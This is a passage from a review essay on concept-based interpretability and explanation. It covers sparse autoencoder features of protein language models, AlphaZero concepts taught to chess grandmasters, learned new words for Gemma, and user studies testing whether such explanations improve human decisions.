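In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small ESM-2 protein model with six layers of 320 neurons. They split each layer into 10,240 features and compared these with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, such as binding sites. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. When they shuffled the model's weights, no features matched these concepts, although hundreds still responded to particular amino acids. The matches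 therefore depend on what the model learned, but some features reflect only the input.

The test was fairly lenient. Simon and Zou counted a region of a protein as found if the feature activated anywhere in it. A feature that found every region would pass even if almost two-thirds of the amino acids that activated it lay outside the concept.

Even so, Swiss-Prot concepts labeled fewer than 20% of the features across all layers. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* reports that features of a larger model, with 3 billion weights, captured 233 of 476 concepts (48.9%), compared with 15–20% for the small ESM-2. But at most 2,677 pairs of a feature and a concept matched, so no more than about 13% of the larger model's 20,480 features can have matched any concept.

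A feature may match no label because the database is incomplete, even if people already have the concept. One feature activated on a single amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Swiss-Prot label for this pattern, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the exception. Another feature responded to a "hexapeptide beta helix", a shape that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. Other databases also have limited coverage. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading catalogue of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025.

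The vocabulary can also be too coarse. Three features matched the same label, which describes a barrel-shaped structure in one family of receptors. Only one was specific to that family, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two also responded to similar barrels in other proteins, and scored 0.793 and 0.611. Someone who read only the labels would think all three features responded to the same thing.

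Some unmatched features may be new to biologists. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied small antibodies and found features associated with heat resistance. Some picked out known causes, such as bonds between sulphur atoms, and others amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. These amino acids are candidates for experiments. Experts still had to interpret most features by hand.

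Language models can do some of this work. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would activate on new proteins. The median correlation with the real activations was 0.72, and it was almost the same whether or not a feature matched Swiss-Prot. But Claude also received database information about the new proteins, and it predicted only the highest activation in each protein, not where it occurred. Claude could therefore predict well from a description of a protein family, even if that description didn't identify what the feature detects.

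*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC (2026)* reports that GPT-5 agents have since described all 16,384 ESMC features, including 2,984 as binding sites and 1,189 as catalytic. A language model can describe almost anything, so these descriptions don't mean that human categories fit every feature.

Simon and Zou also tested how a few features affect the model's predictions. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position. When they raised the value of a feature for this pattern at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Features for glycine in general affected only the prediction at the position they changed. This kind of test is better evidence for an interpretation than a matching label, but they tried it only on this simple pattern.

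### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a useful category that only a network has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with four current or former world chess champions in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

They looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. A concept was a direction v in the activations that satisfied

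v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, where z stands for the activations. Among the directions that did so, they took the one with the smallest total weight, to leave out irrelevant information.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Can another program learn it?** The team trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. To make sure that this student didn't already know the concept, they required it to agree with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the examples at the start. This requirement removed 97.6% of the concepts.
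- **Is it new?** The team tried to rebuild each direction from activations on AlphaZero's games and from activations on human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better result, which removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

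| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply that it is at least 0.3. Even then, the gain would be statistically significant, though less clearly.

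The larger weakness is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The players may have done better because the new puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for strange moves. The team did run a control for the computer students, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Giving some grandmasters random positions would have tested the same thing in people. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

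It is also unclear how alien these concepts are to people. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can drive it away with a pawn, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which exposes Black's king, and White can later sacrifice the queen. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, so only the combination was new. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept.

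### Would new words help?

The grandmasters had no word for what they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose making up new words for such concepts. They argue that existing words encourage people to see familiar ideas in a machine. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. A new word for what it detects would remind researchers that the concept overlaps only partly with what people mean by sentiment.

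They tested the idea on Gemma, a Google language model that represents every word as a list of numbers. They added a new word and trained only its numbers, using pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. Gemma therefore behaves as before unless a prompt contains the new word.

Two of the words each taught Gemma a human concept. One made it much more likely to write responses of a requested length, and the other made its responses more varied. When Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so it had about a 20% chance of finding a random target in 100 guesses, while random guessing has a 69% chance in 10. With the second word, Gemma's guesses varied more and it was much more likely to find the target.

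A third word was meant to convey a concept in the other direction, from the machine to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them itself, and the team trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for something "extremely" like the new word and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not". For a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave an effusive answer to the first prompt and responded to the second by refusing to give unsafe recipes.

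One objection is that a word explains little if people can't apply it. Hewitt and colleagues answer a related objection, that existing words are enough, by pointing out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". But they accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that a new word has to be close enough to what its users already know. They count a word as a success if people can do something useful with it. For example, a user could get better answers with Gemma's word for "good" without knowing what the word means.

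The team interpreted this new word using existing ones, such as "effusive". A stricter test would be to show people responses that Gemma wrote with and without the word, then ask them to sort new responses into the two groups. The grandmasters' last round of puzzles was a test of this kind, and they improved without having a word for the concept.

### A bottleneck built from the network's own features

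De Santis and colleagues use a network's features to decide which human concepts a bottleneck model should have. They split an image classifier's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Given ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, GPT-4.1 suggests a name for it. GPT-4.1 also labels each of up to about 1,000 images by whether the named concept is present. The team then trains the bottleneck model with these labels.

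The researchers could have used the autoencoder's features directly, but they regard a name as "only a hypothesis" about what a feature does, so the bottleneck learns the named concept instead. If a feature has no human equivalent, GPT-4.1 supplies the nearest description, and the new model loses whatever that description leaves out. The result is a new model that uses human concepts, and its explanations don't describe the original network.

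The team compared several bottleneck models when about five concepts accounted for 95% of the evidence for or against each class. In both older methods shown here, a language model writes the list of concepts.

| Images | Original network | Network's own features | Language model's list, labeled by an object detector | Language model's list, scored by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 58.1% |
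| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of thing | 76.2% | 72.2% | Too costly | 62.2% |

Starting from the network's own features seems to produce a more useful list of concepts. For skin lesions, the language model had suggested concepts such as "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show. But GPT-4.1 may label images better than the object detector, so part of the advantage could come from the labels. The team could test this by using GPT-4.1 to label images with the language model's concepts too.

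Leakage remains a problem. On the bird images, the team replaced the concepts with random words. When ten or more concepts contributed to a decision, the model with random words was about as accurate as the one with real concepts. The real concepts had a clear advantage only when three to five contributed.

Names can also be wrong. Several concepts for ordinary moles had names that referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 was describing a side effect of the highlighting on its example images. Other names made it easy to find a mistake in the model's reasoning. The model wrongly diagnosed one lesion as basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

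### Changing the ontology, the people or the model

When a network's features don't fit the available vocabulary, people can extend the ontology, learn the new concept themselves or make the model use concepts they already have.

Extending the ontology works best when specialists recognise the missing category, as with the hexapeptide beta helix. The category then needs only an entry, a place in the hierarchy and some examples. If nobody recognises the category, an entry called "Feature 9046" would be no more informative than "X7" in the bird ontology. Even terms that experts write themselves can be hard to share, as when radiologists disagreed about "enhancing asymmetry".

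Teaching is the only response that gives people the model's knowledge, but it is slow. Each grandmaster spent a long time on three or four concepts and didn't learn all of them. Teaching could be worthwhile for a radiologist who will use the same system for years, but not for someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan.

Users have the least to learn when the model is made to use existing concepts, but the effect depends on which part of the system changes. *ProtSAE (2025)* uses database annotations while training a sparse autoencoder, so that the autoencoder's features follow known biological concepts. This makes the features easier to read, but the underlying protein model stays the same and may still rely on something other than those concepts. A bottleneck changes how the system reaches its answers, but it risks leakage and usually reduces accuracy. In the experiments by De Santis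 and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

That loss is easier to accept if the model knows little that experts don't. But a version of AlphaZero limited to established chess concepts would probably miss many of the moves that the grandmasters missed.

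## Do people judge better with these explanations?

Explaining a model in familiar concepts can be worth a small loss of accuracy if it helps people make better decisions. However, according to Bogani and colleagues, most user studies of concept-based explanations don't measure how well people and a model perform together. Researchers more often ask participants whether an explanation is clear or informative.

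### Liking an explanation and catching a mistake

User studies measure at least five different things:

| What the study measures | A typical question to participants |
|---|---|
| Liking or trust | How convincing do you find this explanation? |
| Understanding | According to this tree, can education affect the decision? |
| Predicting the model | What will the model answer for this new case? |
| Deciding correctly | Is this email fraudulent? |
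| Noticing the model's errors | Is this email fraudulent? (The model's answer is wrong.) |

A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another. People may like an explanation that is false. They may understand a surrogate tree perfectly but mispredict the network wherever its output differs from the tree's. They may also predict a model's answer without realising that the answer is wrong.

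Explanations can raise a person's overall accuracy while making them worse on the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 emails correctly, and a person working alone is right 75% of the time, whether or not the model is right. Alone, the person correctly classifies 15 of the 20 emails the model gets wrong. If explanations convince the person to adopt all of the model's answers, their overall accuracy rises to 80%, but they get all 20 of those emails wrong.

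In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), people who reviewed transactions with a model's score and an explanation decided faster than people who saw only the data. They also agreed with one another more often, but were not significantly more accurate. Similarly, trust increased in the first melanoma study, but accuracy hardly improved.

### What readers of the Trepan Reloaded trees understood

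Confalonieri and colleagues tested understanding with 63 volunteers, recruited from students and the researchers' friends and acquaintances. Of these, 28 had a PhD and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees. Each volunteer saw trees about either loans or heart disease. Each topic had six trees, one made with the ontology and one without it in each of three sizes, and the volunteers did not know which were which.

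In one task, participants used a decision tree to classify a case, such as a man with two children and an income above €50,000. In another, they judged whether a statement was true, for example that a woman's level of education can affect the outcome. In a third, they identified what a rejected applicant could do to change the decision.

| Task | Correct, TREPAN | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Average time, TREPAN | Average time, Trepan Reloaded |
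|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find a way to change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

The volunteers also rated the ontology trees as easier to understand and were more confident in their answers. In the first two tasks, the gains remained after the team controlled for each tree's complexity. But the comparison used only six pairs of trees, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants, not between individual trees. Some of the gain may therefore come from the particular trees the two algorithms produced.

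A more basic limit is that the study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, even if it was wrong about the network. For example, the loan ontology leaves out education, so the correct answer to the statement about education is "false" for any tree built with it, whether or not the network uses education. Similarly, an applicant who finds a way to change the tree's decision may be changing something the network ignores. The study is good evidence that people can read these trees more easily, but it did not test whether they understood the network better or made better decisions about loans or patients.

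### How people rated concept induction

Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, used concept induction and a hierarchy of Wikipedia categories to explain how groups of photographs differ. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged the explanations. In an experiment with photographs of scenes, participants judged these explanations more accurate than partly random ones but less accurate than ones written by people. In a second experiment, the researchers used the method to explain a classifier's errors.

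These ratings show that concept induction can produce descriptions that make sense to people, but not whether knowing about the concepts would help someone spot a network's mistakes.

It is also unclear whether such descriptions need an ontology. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024) had GPT-4 propose the concepts instead, and compared them with concepts from concept induction and from people. In the study by Dalal and colleagues, people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand, so a comparison with partly random explanations is not enough to show what an ontology adds.

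### How many concepts people can handle

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could use concepts to predict a model's answer. One of their explanations for the answer "bedroom" lists 37 weighted concepts. For instance, a bed adds 4.2 points and a coffee table subtracts 1.5.

In the study, 125 people recruited online each looked at ten images. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and a program used their choices to score four possible scenes. The highest-scoring scene counted as the group's prediction. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each possible answer.

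| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct predictions of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The team used only images for which the correct concepts led to the model's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. More than a third of the predictions were wrong because participants missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there. The small advantage over example images could easily be due to chance, since scores varied widely between participants.

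When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants how many concepts an explanation should have, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. They therefore recommend no more than 32, whereas the original bottleneck model for birds had 112. But this limit reflects what people prefer, and recognition was already much worse with 16 concepts than with 8.

A short list can still mislead. The same paper labeled 123 units of one network using two collections of photographs, and 60 of the units received very different labels. One unit was labeled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. Both labels are easy to read, so a readability test would not reveal the problem.

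### Emails and sparrows

The 2026 study by Bogani and colleagues is the most direct test of whether named concepts improve decisions. They note that two earlier experiments on performance had only 13 and 15 people per group. Their own study had 705 participants, of whom 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent and 342 distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows.

The team assigned participants to four groups. The first worked alone, and the second saw the model's answer. The third also saw six concepts, coloured blue if the model had detected them and grey if it hadn't. The fourth could click on these concepts to change them and see whether the answer changed. The concepts for emails included time pressure and requests to open an attachment, while those for birds were visible features such as a striped chest.

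Every participant classified ten items without feedback. The model classified eight of them correctly, so a participant who always followed it would score 80%.

| What participants saw | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the email or photograph | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
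| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the other columns and could be off by a few points because of rounding.

With emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not significant. When the model was wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). The 68% was not significantly better than the accuracy of people working alone, so the concepts seem to have protected people from a misleading label without improving their own judgment. The model was wrong about only two emails in ten, so a gain of 13 points on those emails adds just 2.6 points to overall accuracy.

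The results for birds were different. Both groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone, while the group with only the label did not. But the improvement came from images that the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong, the unaided group appears to have done best, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was between the unaided group and the group with fixed concepts (p = 0.058). In this task, the concepts helped mainly by leading people to accept correct answers, and there is no sign that they helped people notice wrong ones.

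The bird study excluded 209 of its 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. The people who remained in that group may have been especially attentive, and if so, the study underestimates how much the model helped.

### Did editing the concepts help?

Editing the concepts' values could in principle have prevented every mistake about the birds, because the model always gave the right answer when all six concepts had the values recorded for the species. For emails, it was right 93% of the time when the concepts had their recorded values.

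Participants left most of the model's mistakes unchanged. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected bird concepts and 22% of the wrongly detected email concepts. They were more selective with birds, changing only 5% of the correctly detected concepts, compared with 9% for emails. About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did.

The fairest test of editing is to compare the groups with fixed and editable concepts, because participants did not choose their group. Accuracy for emails was 83% in both groups, and accuracy for birds differed by one percentage point. Simply being able to edit the concepts made no measurable difference.

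Bogani and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the people who did edit. Participants were right on 88% of the bird images where they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% of the others. Excluding participants who never edited anything, the editable group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% with only the label (p = 0.049). With emails, editing made no significant difference (82% with edits and 83% without).

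But the people who edited may already have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out non-editors did not produce a similar gain in the email study. Extra effort may help more in examining an unfamiliar bird than in rereading an email, though, so this only partly answers the objection. Participants may also have edited mainly the images whose features were easiest to see. A better test would ask people to check every concept for a random half of the images.

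Leakage was also possible in this interface, because participants saw each concept only as present or absent while the model used its exact score. The instructions warned that the same set of blue and grey boxes could lead to different answers.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when the task is hard for the user, the concepts are easy to identify, and the user actively edits them. When two of the researchers labeled the concepts themselves, they initially agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails, which fits the second condition. However, the bird task was also less familiar than the email task, so the study can't show whether the clearer concepts or the unfamiliarity mattered. Testing an unfamiliar task with vague concepts would help to separate the two, and many medical tasks are like that for a beginner.

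Showing concepts can also do harm. In an exploratory analysis of the bird task, participants who could not edit the concepts seemed more likely to reject a correct answer when the model had misdetected some of them. This did not happen when participants could edit the concepts. The effect was small, but it suggests that poorly detected concepts could make users distrust a model whose answers are good.

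### Trust in malaria explanations

In *Semantic Explanation for Malaria Diagnosis*, Jillahi, Usman and Nche (2026) asked specialists about an explanation based on an actual ontology. Their network identifies the species and life stage of malaria parasites in images of blood. They trained it on three sets of labels, one from experts and two from another network. For one of the other network's sets, a reasoner used an ontology to remove the 5.7% of labels that had impossible combinations of species and stage.

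Three parasitologists then reviewed the results without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust was 4.7 for the model trained on expert labels, 4.4 for the one trained on labels checked by the ontology, and 3.6 for the one trained on unchecked labels.

This result is preliminary, as Jillahi and colleagues acknowledge, because there were only three reviewers. The model with the ontology also classified 90.5% of pixels correctly, compared with 82.1% for the one trained on unchecked labels, so the reviewers may have trusted it more because its images were better, regardless of the explanations.

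The explanations add facts that follow from the model's answer. If the network identifies *Plasmodium falciparum* at a certain stage, the reasoner adds that the cell should contain Maurer's clefts, structures too small for the network to detect in these images. Jillahi and colleagues are careful to call this an "expected feature". But if the network names the wrong species, the reasoner will still list that species' expected features, and high trust in the explanation would make the error harder to catch.

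### What a decisive trial would compare

In *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, a review written in Portuguese, Maddalena, Baião and colleagues searched for work published from 2018 to 2025 and selected 31 articles from 440 records. They conclude that ontologies tend to make explanations richer in meaning and could improve users' understanding, but that empirical evidence for this remains limited.

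The reviewers marked 17 of the 31 articles as relevant to how ontologies affect explanations and users. That question covers both how much an explanation can express and how well people understand it, so far fewer of the articles may have tested explanations on users. The review also omits conference papers, where much AI research appears, and the Trepan Reloaded study.

To find out whether an ontology helps people judge better, a trial would need at least four groups working on the same cases:

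- people without AI;
- people who see only the model's answer;
- people who see the answer with a plain-text explanation made without an ontology;
- people who see the answer with an explanation based on an ontology.

Comparing the plain-text group with the ontology group is the most important test of whether the ontology helps. If the plain-text group does as well, the benefit comes from having an explanation at all, and nobody needs to build or maintain an ontology to get it. Both explanations should be about equally long and draw on the same evidence about the model. A fifth group could see fluent explanations written without access to the model's workings. If those helped just as much, the benefit would not come from the content of the real explanations.

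Studies should assign participants to groups at random, which would avoid the fixed order of the melanoma studies and supply the control group that the grandmaster study lacked. The participants should also be people who would use the system, because the best format for an explanation depends on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an AI agent's actions. Overall, they predicted better with decision trees than with text, but people with little computing experience did better with one of the text versions.

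A study's main result should be people's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong, reported separately from their accuracy on the rest. This takes many more answers than a test of overall accuracy. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 68% requires about 220 independent answers per group on such cases. Bogani and colleagues had about 180 per group in the email task. Detecting a rise from 63% to 68% would take about 1,400 per group.
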